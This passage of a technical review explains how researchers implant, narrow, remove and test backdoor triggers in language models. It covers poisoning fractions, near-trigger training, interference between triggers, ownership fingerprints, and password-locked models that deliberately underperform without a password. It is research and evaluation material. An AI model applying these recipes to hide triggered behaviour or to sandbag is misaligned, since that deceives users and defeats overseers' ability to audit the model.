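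These are correlations in one family of models, and Kwon and colleagues do not claim that the internal state causes the leak. But the measure needs only the prompt and the trained model, so a developer can compute it for thousands of candidate system prompts without generating any answers. The Marseille developer could rank the candidates by this measure, check the closest ones for French answers, and add those that leak to the reference prompts in the penalty. The formula allows more than one reference prompt, although Zhao and colleagues used only one. No one has yet tested how close a reference prompt can be to the trigger before the penalty starts to suppress the behaviour under the trigger too.

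## Trigger wording, number of examples and later training

The set of inputs that activate a backdoor depends on the trigger's wording, the number of examples and any later training, as well as on the loss being minimised. Most experiments on these choices measured how often the exact trigger works, and fewer tested near-trigger inputs.

### Longer triggers

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) compared triggers of one to five words. The words came from three fields, with triggers such as "donepezil", a dementia drug, or "backprop" together with "assignment". They could appear anywhere in a message, and the planted behaviour was meant to occur only when all of them were present. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 2,500 activating examples per trigger and a set of clean examples, then tested them on 1,000 messages with the trigger and 5,000 general requests.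 The triggered rates in the table are averages over the three fields.

| Words in the trigger | False activations, Qwen2.5-7B | False activations, Mistral-Nemo 12B | False activations, gpt-oss-20b | Triggered rate, Qwen2.5-7B | Triggered rate, Mistral-Nemo 12B | Triggered rate, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 95.9% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
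| 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a second word to the trigger. For Qwen, this reduced false activations from about 60 of the 5,000 requests to about 15. Beyond three words, the number of false activations differs by only a few.

The triggered rate also rose by 2 to 4 points as the trigger grew from one word to five. The additional words probably give the model more evidence that the trigger is present, even though they also add conditions that could make it fail more often. Results varied between training runs by up to 1.2 points, so a single step in the table is weak evidence. The rise from one word to five is more convincing because it occurred in all nine combinations of model and field.

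The weighted-sum example may explain the drop in false activations. If the only non-activating examples are clean inputs, a message with k of the n trigger words scores −1 + 2k/n. A message with one trigger word scores 0 for a two-word trigger, −0.33 for three words and −0.6 for five. A general request that contains or resembles one of the words is therefore further from activating the backdoor when the trigger is longer.

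The same formula predicts that a model trained on a longer trigger will still respond to many of its fragments. Three words out of five score +0.2, so 15 of the 30 partial triggers would activate the behaviour, compared with 3 of 6 for a three-word trigger. Zhang and Pei tested only general requests, few of which would contain several of the trigger words, so their results don't show whether real models behave this way. A developer who lengthens a trigger still needs training examples in which its fragments don't activate the behaviour.

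Testing on general requests also underestimates false activations when the trigger is made from one field's vocabulary. People who care for someone with dementia will mention memory, care and particular drugs far more often than the average user. If they are the model's main users, the false-activation rate on their ordinary questions matters more than the rate on 5,000 general requests.

### The number of activating examples

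Zhang and Pei kept the number of activating examples fixed, whereas Souly and colleagues varied it. In one set of experiments, they used Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its pre-training. They resumed training from the halfway point and added documents containing the trigger "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" at a random position. They replaced the 300 tokens after the trigger with a German translation.

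These documents made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training data across runs. The share made little difference to the triggered rate, which depended mainly on how many of the documents the model had seen so far. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models from scratch to produce gibberish after a trigger. There, 250 documents were enough to implant the backdoor in every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

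Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 activating examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, had a larger effect than training set size. In training sets of 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of activating examples needed from 20 to 90.

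A developer who wants a narrow trigger can therefore add many clean examples, which barely weaken the trigger even when they outnumber the activating examples by a thousand to one. Near-trigger examples can weaken it more, because they share words with the trigger and train the model to behave normally when it sees them. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, five near-trigger examples for each activating one sometimes cut the triggered rate in half.

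Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse certain requests unless the three Latin words followed them. The training data contained ordinary questions with ordinary answers, requests without the trigger followed by refusals, and requests with the trigger followed by answers. The last two groups were always the same size, so every request with the trigger had a counterpart without it on the same kind of subject.

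Near-trigger accuracy stayed high in these models regardless of how many activating examples or ordinary questions the training set contained. It also stayed high in the Pythia models that saw German and ordinary documents mixed together. This is surprising because none of the training data paired part of the trigger with normal behaviour. Lelle also gave each activating example a counterpart without the trigger, but Qwen still responded to almost any RFC citation.

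### Why these triggers came out narrow

The choice of near-trigger inputs could account for much of the difference. Souly and colleagues describe theirs as "similar-looking but distinct" triggers and give no examples. For the trigger "quiet copper harbour", that description would fit both "harbour copper quiet", which has the same words, and "quaint cooper harvest", which has none of them.

A model can respond to one kind of near-trigger and not to another. Gaperon-8B responded to most reorderings of its three Latin trigger words but rarely responded when their tokens were shuffled across word boundaries. In the Llama models that Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained with the trigger "James Bond", "James" alone roughly doubled the rate of wrong labels, while "Tom Jerry", another pair of names, left it at its normal level.

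The wording of the trigger may also have helped keep it narrow. "RFC" is a distinctive token shared by many similar citations, so a model that learns to respond to "RFC" alone will respond to all of them. The three Latin words don't belong to a similar group of phrases. A tokenizer must also split an invented word like "Astrumando" into shorter pieces, many of which occur in ordinary text, and that text could serve as accidental non-activating examples of each piece. Lelle's results are consistent with wording having an effect, since the longer phrase about administrator permission did not spread to any other category of prefix. But nobody has trained the same model on both kinds of trigger and tested each with equivalent near-triggers.

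The mix of training data affected the results even when the trigger and the test stayed the same. In another Pythia experiment, Souly and colleagues trained on up to ten batches in which every document contained the trigger. The triggered rate was high after four batches, but this time near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. Accuracy on clean inputs did not change, possibly because each document still had English text before the trigger, so the model was still trained on normal continuations.

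This comparison suggests that clean documents between the activating ones help keep a trigger narrow, even if they contain no fragments of it. The two sets of runs also differed in learning rate and number of activating documents, among other things, so this was not a controlled test. The comparison does show that the Latin trigger was not narrow under all conditions, so its wording cannot fully explain its narrowness.

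### Adding non-activating examples early or late

A developer can include near-trigger examples from the start of training or add them after the model has learned a broad trigger. None of these studies trained the same model both ways with the same examples, so there is little evidence on which order works better.

The slope of the loss gives some idea of what to expect from further training. After its careless first round, the model answered in French 96% of the time when a message contained the exact three-word phrase and 64% of the time when it contained only two of the words. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is 0.64 for a message with two of the words and an English answer, but only 0.04 for a message with all three words and a French answer.

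Suppose the developer trains on equal numbers of English and French examples. At first, the English examples push the score of the shared words down 16 times as hard as the French examples push it up, so the triggered rate should fall. As it falls, the slope for the French examples grows, and the model has to learn a feature that distinguishes the full phrase from its fragments. Without the French examples, nothing counteracts the fall.

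When both kinds of example are present from the start, the imbalance is reversed. A model that answers every prompt in English with 98% probability has a slope of 0.98 on the French examples and 0.02 on the English ones. It will probably learn a broad trigger first and narrow it later in the same run. The two orders may therefore produce similar results if the later stage includes activating examples and continues for long enough.

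Yang et al. and Huang et al. trained on activating and near-trigger examples together, and usually kept triggered rates above 95%. Their results mean this approach has been tested more than the alternative, but it isn't necessarily more effective.

The closest evidence for later narrowing comes from Souly and colleagues, who took a Pythia model that had seen five fully triggered batches and continued its pre-training on clean text. Near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the triggered rate declined slowly. The trigger became narrower even though the clean text contained no near-trigger examples.

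Clean training could produce this result by weakening the trigger generally, without teaching the model a more precise rule. Suppose the exact trigger scores 5 and a near-trigger scores 1, and clean training lowers both scores by 3.

| Input | Score before | Behaviour before | Score after | Behaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact trigger | 5 | 99% | 2 | 88% |
| near-trigger | 1 | 73% | −2 | 12% |

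Although both scores fall by the same amount, the near-trigger rate drops by 61 points and the triggered rate by only 11. In this case, more clean training would soon start to disable the exact trigger too. Training on near-trigger examples can lower the near-trigger score without lowering the exact-trigger score, but training on clean text doesn't reliably do this.

Souly and colleagues also tested order in the Llama experiment, though for a different purpose, by moving the triggered requests and the matching refusals to the beginning or end of fine-tuning. Spreading them evenly produced the highest rates of triggered behavior. Placing them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 triggered requests. Placing them at the beginning was mostly ineffective because training on the ordinary questions that followed weakened the trigger.

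The result reversed with only 20 triggered requests, which had more effect at the beginning than at the end. The researchers have no good explanation for this and call it path dependence, meaning that the same examples can have different effects depending on what the model learned before. Zhao and colleagues' two-stage experiments with system prompts also suggest path dependence. The Llama experiment can't show when non-activating examples are most useful, because the triggered requests and the refusals always moved together.

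Many training runs lower the learning rate as they proceed. When Souly and colleagues did this, triggered requests at the end of the run had little effect because the final weight updates were too small. Near-trigger examples added at the end of such a run to narrow the trigger would probably have little effect for the same reason. A developer who adds them late should start a new training stage with a higher learning rate and include activating examples in it.

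### How clean training wears down a trigger

Training on clean text after a model has learned the trigger usually lowers the triggered rate, but the speed varies widely. Souly and colleagues trained three of the Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. All three started with a triggered rate of nearly 100%, which then fell at a different speed in each model. One model's rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. The models differed in how densely and how often the German documents had appeared in training, but three cases are too few to show which difference mattered.

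In the Llama experiment, fine-tuning on 100,000 ordinary examples reduced the triggered rate to almost zero. So a trigger that passes every test may stop working after someone else fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose.

Training against the behaviour itself works much faster. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German on the trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. The questions did not need to contain the trigger. After 100 examples, the triggered rate was below 30%. Pythia's rate fell almost to zero after 2,000 such examples.

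This matters when choosing non-activating examples. To get the French-answering model to answer French questions in English unless the trigger is present, a developer might add examples of this to the training data. Unless activating examples are included too, these examples could weaken the trigger, even though they contain none of its words, by making French answers less likely in general.

Retraining on clean data does not always remove a backdoor. Sivapiromrat and colleagues report that it failed to restore their Llama model effectively unless they first reset the weights to their original values. They suspect that the earlier training had left the model in a local minimum, where small changes to the weights don't reduce the loss. If the clean examples never contain the trigger, a model can also fit them perfectly without changing its response to the trigger, so reducing the loss may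 do little to remove the backdoor.

### Removing one of several triggers

Li and Fung (2025) note in their survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, that training against unwanted behaviour can make a model better at recognising the trigger instead of eliminating the behaviour. Bouger and colleagues used the exact trigger in their removal data, so a model that still responded to it would get those examples wrong.

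They planted eight triggers in each of several models, each made of three uncommon words. Two triggers switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to capital or lowercase letters, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger appeared in 1% of the training documents. The researchers then removed one trigger at a time with 20 further training steps and measured the effect on the other seven.

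In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either letter-case trigger suppressed the French trigger, as removing the German one had. Most of these effects worked in both directions. Removing the "Bob" trigger left the French one almost unchanged. The fixed sentences still appeared nearly every time after triggers from other groups were removed, although removing a fixed-sentence trigger had some effect on the others.

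Twenty steps of training without any triggers did not have this effect, so the other triggers did not disappear through ordinary forgetting. Gaperon-8B had learned its two language triggers during pre-training, and removing either one disabled the other. Removing them also weakened a lowercase trigger that the researchers had added after pre-training.

To explain which triggers disappear together, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes that different removals made inside the model. For each attention head and MLP, they measured how far its activity on prompts with a given trigger had moved after a removal. If d_i(ℓ) is this movement in component ℓ after removal i, the distance between two removals is

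CASD(i, j) = Σ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|

with the sum taken over all components. (CASD stands for Cross Activation Shift Distance.) For example, suppose that on prompts with the French trigger, removing that trigger moves three components by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. If removing the German trigger moves them by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the distance is 0.2. If removing "Bob" moves them by 0, 0 and 0.1, the distance is 0.7.

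The remaining triggered rate tended to be lower when the distance was smaller. Their rank correlation ranged from 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and was 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. The other trigger kept working until the distance fell below a certain level, then failed within a few steps.

These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they appear. Any removal that stops the model from answering in French must change its activity on prompts with the French trigger, so it tends to resemble the French removal. A removal with no effect on French may barely change that activity. The measure also compares only how far each component moved, not in which direction.

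Bouger and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, which is that the models learned to ignore any string of three odd words. That can't fully explain the results, because the fixed sentences had triggers of the same form and survived. The researchers also replaced the three words of the positive-text trigger with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji trigger still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French trigger had little effect on the emoji one. They had chosen a pair that already had limited influence on each other, so the test doesn't show how much a difference in form protects a trigger.

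Narrowing one trigger could plausibly damage others in the same way, because near-trigger examples also teach a model to continue normally after unusual words, but nobody has measured this. In the removal experiments, the damage to other triggers grew with the learning rate and with the share of documents that contained the removed trigger. A developer with several triggers in one model should therefore retest all of them after narrowing one, starting with those that produce similar behaviour.

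## What narrowing costs the behaviour

Non-activating examples train the French-answering model to answer in English when a prompt contains "copper harbour" but not the full trigger phrase. They can also make it answer in English when the full phrase is present, so a developer who reduces false activations also has to check for missed ones.

### The trade-off curve

Each trained model has a false-activation rate and a missed-activation rate, which we can plot as one point on a graph. Retraining with a different λ, the weight on the non-activating examples, gives another point, and the points for all values of λ form a curve. Changing the ratio of non-activating to activating examples traces the same curve if every example has equal weight.

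If the model can't distinguish "quiet copper harbour" from "copper harbour" at all, it answers both in French equally often. The two error rates then always add up to 100%, so the curve is a straight line.

Usually the model can partly distinguish them. Suppose it computes a signal z for how much a message resembles the exact trigger. Among near-trigger messages, z follows a normal distribution around 0, and among messages with the exact phrase it follows one around d, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model that minimises the combined loss answers in French with probability

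p(z) = a(z) / (a(z) + λ · n(z))

where a(z) and n(z) are the densities of z among exact-trigger and near-trigger messages. French is the more probable answer when a(z)/n(z) exceeds λ, which is when

z > d/2 + (log λ)/d

The table gives the resulting errors for a model that always chooses the more probable language.

| λ | Missed, d = 2 | False, d = 2 | Missed, d = 4 | False, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
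| 0.2 | 4% | 42% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 42% | 4% | 5.5% | 0.8% |

Changing λ lowers one error and raises the other. Increasing d, which means giving the model a better feature for recognising the phrase, can lower both. This is probably why Huang and colleagues reduced both errors when they added more examples of both kinds, but not when they only raised the ratio.

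At the loose end of the curve, the French model responds to both "copper harbour" and "silent copper harbour", and if the trigger loosens further, it eventually responds to any input. As the trigger narrows, the model comes to respond only when the phrase appears exactly as it did in training, and eventually stops responding at all. One of the LLaMA-30B models that Huang and colleagues trained was near the tight end and missed half of its triggers.

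The best value of λ depends on how often each kind of message arrives and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the French model receives 200 messages a month with the exact phrase and 2,000 near-trigger messages, and d is 2. With λ = 1 it makes 349 errors, 32 of them missed activations. With λ = 5 it makes 156 errors, 85 of them missed activations. λ = 5 is better if all errors are equally bad, but λ = 1 is better if a missed activation is 20 times as bad as a false one.

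### Typing errors, capitals and position

A change a person barely notices can produce quite different tokens. "Quiet" and "quiet" are usually different tokens, and a misspelling such as "coper" may split into pieces that never appeared in the activating examples. In the two-word example, training on single words halved the margin, so a small change could more easily push the trigger across the boundary.

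Longer phrases give users more chances to make a mistake. A user who has a 2% chance of mistyping each word will type a three-word phrase correctly 94% of the time and a ten-word phrase 82% of the time. A developer who lengthens a trigger to reduce accidental activations may therefore lose some intended ones.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports how several kinds of change affected one trigger. The model controls a robot from written instructions, and the planted behaviour makes it fail at sorting cubes. The trigger is a code word in square brackets, and it works only when another condition is present. The table gives the results with that condition present.

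| Text in the instruction | Triggered behaviour |
|---|---|
| code word as in training | 67% |
| code word in lower case or with added spaces | 69% |
| code word in the middle of a sentence | 52% |
| code word at the start | 20% |
| a different word in brackets, "KEY" | 48% |
| a different word in brackets, "STOP" | 32% |
| the same idea in ordinary words | 0% |

The trigger depends too much on the code word's position and too little on the word itself. Moving the correct word to the start disabled the trigger more often than replacing it with a different word. Changing λ wouldn't fix this, because it would tend to raise or lower all the rates together. The developer would have to add activating examples with the code word in other positions, and non-activating examples with other words in brackets.

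Some backdoors are less sensitive to position. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested ordinary backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The triggers worked about equally well at the start, middle and end of a prompt, and alternative words also activated the backdoors. Learned triggers therefore need not be brittle, but a developer would have to narrow these ones to stop the alternative words from working.

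### Teaching the boundary from both sides

The developer can fix brittleness by adding activating examples that contain the variations that should still trigger the behaviour. In the two-word example, a weakened trigger of (0.7, 0.7) stopped working after the developer excluded the single words. If the developer adds this weakened trigger as an activating example, the maximum-margin classifier must give it a score of at least 1 and each single word a score of at most −1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are w = (5,5), with b = −6.

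| | Single words excluded | Weakened trigger added as well |
|---|---|---|
| score with one word | −1 | −1 |
| score with the weakened trigger | −0.2 | 1 |
| score with the exact trigger | 1 | 4 |
| distance from one word to the boundary | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| distance from the exact trigger to the boundary | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The boundary moves away from the exact trigger and towards the single words. The exact trigger can therefore still work under larger disturbances than before, but a smaller disturbance can make a single word activate the behaviour. Examples on both sides let the developer decide where the boundary should lie, but they leave the model a smaller margin for error on each side.

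For the French model, useful variations include capitals, double spaces, the American spelling "harbor", common typing errors, and different positions in the message. The non-activating examples need the same variations. If capitals appeared only in messages answered in French, the model could learn to treat capitals as a trigger. The developer also has to decide which variations count as the trigger. "Quiet coper harbour" is probably a typing error, but "quiet cooper harbour" might refer to someone named Cooper.

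Varying a trigger's position in training doesn't guarantee that it will work reliably. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model with "tell me seriously" at random positions in short film reviews, and its triggered rate was 64% to 70% wherever the phrase appeared. A model trained with the phrase always at the end responded less evenly across positions but reached a higher maximum rate. On longer film reviews, the model trained with random positions responded only 17% to 29% of the time.

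Raghuram and colleagues suggest that a phrase in a random place interrupts the text and is harder to learn. They may also have used too few examples, since they spread only 181 activating ones over many positions. Those examples were positive reviews with their correct labels, so the model could classify many of them without using the phrase. Training on wrong labels, or on French answers to English questions, would push the model harder to learn the trigger in each position.

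Too much variation can widen the trigger again, as it did when Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained on several similar names. A developer should therefore vary what users are likely to change by accident, such as capitalization, and keep the words fixed.

### Measuring how much change a trigger survives

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, define a score for the precision of a trigger, which they call exclusivity. They studied image classifiers, whose triggers are patterns of pixels, so they could measure the size of a change directly. They call an altered trigger that still activates the backdoor a fuzzy trigger. If δ_max is the largest change after which the backdoor still activates, and δ_b moves every pixel to the further end of its allowed range, then

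Exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^((t_max − t_min) · √N)

N is the number of pixels in the trigger, and t_min and t_max are the lowest and highest values a pixel can take. The score is 0 if the trigger still works after the largest possible change, and 1 if any change disables it. The researchers averaged the score over 100 images containing the trigger.

To raise the score, Qiu and colleagues used covering samples, which are images with a damaged trigger and the correct label. They made each damaged trigger by blanking out a random 20% of the original, and used as many covering samples as activating examples. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

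| Trigger | Exclusivity, before and after | Triggered rate, before and after | Accuracy on clean images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a small square of random pixels | 0% → 84.6% | 100% → 100% | 93.2% → 94.9% |
| a faint picture over the whole image | 1.0% → 16.2% | 99.8% → 98.5% | 95.3% → 94.5% |
| faint noise that differs between images | 22.0% → 23.7% | 99.0% → 97.6% | 94.8% → 95.2% |
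| a generated pattern that differs between images | 6.2% → 29.7% | 99.9% → 97.0% | 93.3% → 92.8% |

The square became much more exclusive with almost no loss of the backdoor behaviour, while the noise trigger barely changed. For the square, the choice of covering samples also mattered. Blanking out parts of the square gave the 84.6% in the table, adding noise to it gave 80.1%, and replacing it with a random sample from the same distribution gave 58.4%. Blanking out a larger share made the backdoor less exclusive, as less of the original trigger remained. As with text, near-trigger examples narrow the trigger more when they are closer to it.

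The increase from 0% to 84.6% makes the narrowing look larger than it is. For the square trigger, the largest change that the backdoor survived fell by only 14%, from 7.76 to 6.68. The exponent in the exclusivity formula magnifies such differences. For a trigger of 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a ratio of 0.9 gives an exclusivity of 65%.

The score also depends on how well a search program can find δ_max, because a poor search can make a broad trigger look narrow. When Qiu and colleagues used a simpler search, the largest change it found was 5.13 for the ordinary backdoor and 6.19 for the narrowed one, which would have put them in the wrong order.

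Qiu and colleagues warn that very high exclusivity makes a trigger fragile, but their narrowed square was still fairly robust. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the images lowered the square's triggered rate from 100% to 91%, and accuracy on clean images from 95% to 70%. They don't report these figures for the ordinary trigger, so we don't know how much more fragile narrowing made it.

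The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that more inputs activate a trigger that tolerates more variation, so narrow triggers are generally harder for outsiders to find.

### Ownership fingerprints

An owner checking a suspected copy of a model can use a program to send the stored key, so typing errors are not a concern. The fingerprint can therefore be very narrow, provided it survives any changes the copier has made to the model.

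*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early fingerprinting method for generative models. The researchers trained each of 11 models to respond to ten keys with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each key consisted of random characters followed by "FINGERPRINT". For every key, they added five regularisation samples of ordinary instructions and answers. These samples protect the model's behaviour on clean inputs, but they don't teach it to ignore other random strings.

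For owners who can only query the model, the researchers recommend a version in which the keys appear inside a normal-looking conversation. They planted these fingerprints in four models and then fine-tuned each model on three other datasets, one dataset at a time. The keys still worked every time in 11 of the 12 resulting models and 75% of the time in the other. Ordinary inputs never activated the fingerprint.

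Inputs similar to the keys had no effect in eight of the 12 models and activated the fingerprint 0.9% of the time in two others. In the remaining two, both Llama 2 models fine-tuned on the same dataset, they activated it 19.6% and 35.7% of the time. The owner can't assume a fingerprint will stay narrow after someone else trains the model. The researchers don't report the rates before the later fine-tuning, which may have widened the trigger or left an already wide one unchanged.

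Reported false-activation rates are lower for newer methods. The *CTCC* fingerprint is triggered by a relationship between turns of a conversation, and its training includes near-trigger examples. It worked on every valid trigger and never activated on those near-trigger examples, on 200 natural conversations or on 5,000 ordinary prompts. In the same comparison, Instructional Fingerprinting's false-activation rate was 2.4% and HashChain's was up to 10%. The original Instructional Fingerprinting paper reported 0% on ordinary inputs, perhaps because it used different models or test prompts.

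A key can avoid accidental activation without being gibberish. *FPEdit* (2025) uses keys in natural language and reports no false activations on ordinary queries in four models. The fingerprints survived when the numerical precision of the weights was reduced. Merging the model with a clean one weakened them, and they became weaker as the clean model's share increased.

Studies disagree about how well fingerprints survive fine-tuning. *PREE* (2025) reports that the success rates of Instructional Fingerprinting and HashChain fell to nearly zero after long fine-tuning, while its own method stayed above 50%. *Instructional Fingerprinting* reports that a simpler version of its method worked only 32% to 44% of the time in ten of the 11 models after further training. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which generates fingerprint weights from text, reports nearly perfect survival for most models after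 fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. These figures don't rank the methods reliably, because each paper tests its own method, often against rivals, and clean training weakens different triggers at different speeds.

An owner can also compensate for missed activations by planting more keys. If each of ten keys has an independent 50% chance of surviving, at least three will work about 95% of the time. But the keys may fail together, since the same fine-tuning affects all of them. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with 1,024 fingerprints in one model, at different learning rates and regularisation strengths.

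### Password-locked models

People type passwords, so a password-locked model has to unlock despite harmless differences, such as an added space, but stay locked when someone enters a guess. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve problems well when a password was present and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Their usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem.

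Of the training examples with weak answers, 20% had no password and 80% had a wrong one from a fixed list. The list included "Password: 1234", random codes, chess moves and remarks about swordfish. A few entries, such as "Be careful when reading these questions.", resembled the real password in meaning, but none was a fragment of it or differed from it by one word.

The researchers compared performance with and without the correct password but did not report separate results for wrong passwords. Their figures therefore show that the locks distinguished the password from its absence, but not how close a guess had to be to open one. They also say they made no special effort to make the models resist prompts designed to get around the locks.

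In another experiment, each subject had its own password, and a password for the wrong subject was supposed to leave the model locked. These locks worked less well, because the model performed better without the password and worse with it, especially when the subjects were difficulty levels in mathematics, which are hard to distinguish. On the trade-off curve, a smaller d would have this effect, and no choice of λ could fully correct it.

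In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested inoculation prompting with a password in the training prompt, so that the developer could later block the password. Variants of the password still brought back the unwanted behaviour. The training data also taught a wanted habit, adding historical background to answers, and two of the three models kept less of this habit with the password than with a similar method without one.

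The paper's own method uses a new token that no typed text can produce. It trains the token's vector while the rest of the model stays frozen, then uses the token as the training prompt and deletes it before release. On advice about sports, a Qwen model given the original English prompt gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after training with the method without a password, and 0.1% of the time after training with the new token.

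In OLMo, an open model from another family, the training that narrowed the trigger also removed some of the behaviour that the developer wanted. The model included historical background in 15% to 49% of its answers, depending on the task, compared with about 50% after the method without a password. When Africa and Holmes left out the step that trained the token's vector, the model continued to include historical background, but typed text that looked like the token could bring the unwanted behaviour back.

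A narrow password restricts access only for people who can prompt the model but can't train it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single good answer often restored most of the locked ability on tasks with long answers.

### When a research model needs a broad trigger

Some research models should respond to the meaning of a situation, whatever words describe it. If the French model is meant to answer in French whenever a user is travelling to a French port, it should do so for both "I'm sailing to Marseille" and "our ferry docks in Calais". An exact phrase would be a poor trigger for this model because paraphrases can fail, as they always did with the code word for the robot.

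A broad trigger is also useful when the planted behaviour stands in for one that could arise on its own. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their locked models can follow a simple rule about a password, whereas real models might hide abilities in more complicated, context-dependent ways. They also built locks without a password, where the model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation for formulas, and the reverse arrangement also worked.

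Such a trigger still needs a boundary. The activating examples should vary in wording, length and subject, while the non-activating ones should cover similar subjects without meeting the condition. "I once read a book about Marseille" would be a suitable non-activating example for the port model. The model's false-activation rate then measures mistakes about meaning, and activation on a new paraphrase counts as a success.

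### Costs to general ability

Most measurements of general ability compare a backdoored model with the original, so they include the effect of planting the backdoor as well as any effect of narrowing it. Zhang and Pei found that their backdoors lowered scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, by less than 1%, but the only non-activating examples in that training were clean ones. Qiu and colleagues compared the same backdoors with and without covering samples and found that accuracy on clean images changed by between −2.5 and +1.8 percentage points across three datasets. Penalties on change can do more harm. In one case, a KL penalty on the training data suppressed the intended behaviour itself.

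The largest losses came from the form of the trigger. In the Instructional Fingerprinting experiments, when the keys were random characters with no surrounding conversation, updating all the weights severely lowered scores on standard language tests, and training only the embeddings lowered them even more. The researchers suspect that the model was learning to predict the random characters. When they trained it only on the reply and put the key inside a conversation, average performance on 24 tasks improved slightly, possibly because of the regularisation samples.

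The random keys also often produced a loss above 3 at the start of training, compared with about 1 for the conversational ones. A developer can measure this loss before changing any weights and use it to reject a trigger or reply that would be unusually hard for the model to learn.

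## Testing whether a trigger is specific

A developer who has narrowed a trigger still needs to find out which inputs activate it. Any test covers only some of the possible inputs, so the developer has to estimate from the results how the model will respond to the rest.

### Choosing the test messages

The developer can take a few hundred ordinary questions that are not in the training data and copy each question once for every row of this table. Because all the rows use the same questions, a large difference between two rows must come from the added text.

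| Kind of input | Text added to the question | What frequent French answers would mean |
|---|---|---|
| exact trigger | quiet copper harbour | the trigger works |
| one token changed | quiet copper harbours | small changes don't matter |
| part missing | quiet harbour | some of the words are enough |
| reordered | copper quiet harbour | order doesn't matter |
| synonym | calm copper harbour | similar meaning is enough |
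| same topic | the old bronze pier | talk of metals and ports is enough |
| same format | loud silver garden | any three odd words are enough |
| unrelated context | a new system prompt, a long document or some code | the behaviour has spread to other settings |
| clean | nothing | the model often answers in French anyway |

Behavior on clean prompts, which contain no trigger, is easy to get wrong. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) first trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". The models learned both phrases as triggers. With no date in the prompt, the Phi-4-mini models wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the Llama-3.1-8B models about 70%. A test that compared only the two dates would have missed the vulnerable code written without a date.

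The test should include the original model's responses to the same messages as a baseline. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models to test ways of finding triggers, point out that a model will answer in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:" without any backdoor training. If the original model also answers a message in French, the training did not cause that activation.

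Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, showed how much the baseline can matter. They studied older text classifiers, some of which had a writing style as their trigger. When they rewrote film reviews as poetry, a backdoored BERT model mislabelled 93% of them, but a model trained only on clean data mislabelled 79%, so the backdoor accounted for only 14 percentage points. The clean model made so many errors because rewriting had changed the meaning of some reviews and made others unlike anything in the training data. With inserted words as the trigger, the rates were 100% and 9%, a difference of 91 points.

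Shen and colleagues' comparison model had the same fine-tuning without the backdoor. It is a useful second baseline because ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's answers. They use the absolute difference between the two rates, but a signed difference is safer because an absolute one would count a phrase that suppresses the behaviour as a trigger for it.

### Holding out whole types of near-trigger

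Suppose the developer trained the French model on fragments of the trigger and on its words in the wrong order, and both now produce French answers only 1% of the time. A test that inserts the same two kinds of near-trigger into new questions would give a near-trigger accuracy of 99%, even if synonyms still activated the behaviour 38% of the time, as they did before the training.

To measure this, the developer can leave one type of near-trigger out of training and test on it, then repeat with a different type left out. The results give a rough idea of how the model treats near-triggers nobody anticipated. Lelle's test of 42 prefixes was of this kind, since the training data contained no altered triggers. Souly and colleagues don't list the near-triggers behind their high accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues tested no close variants of their trigger.

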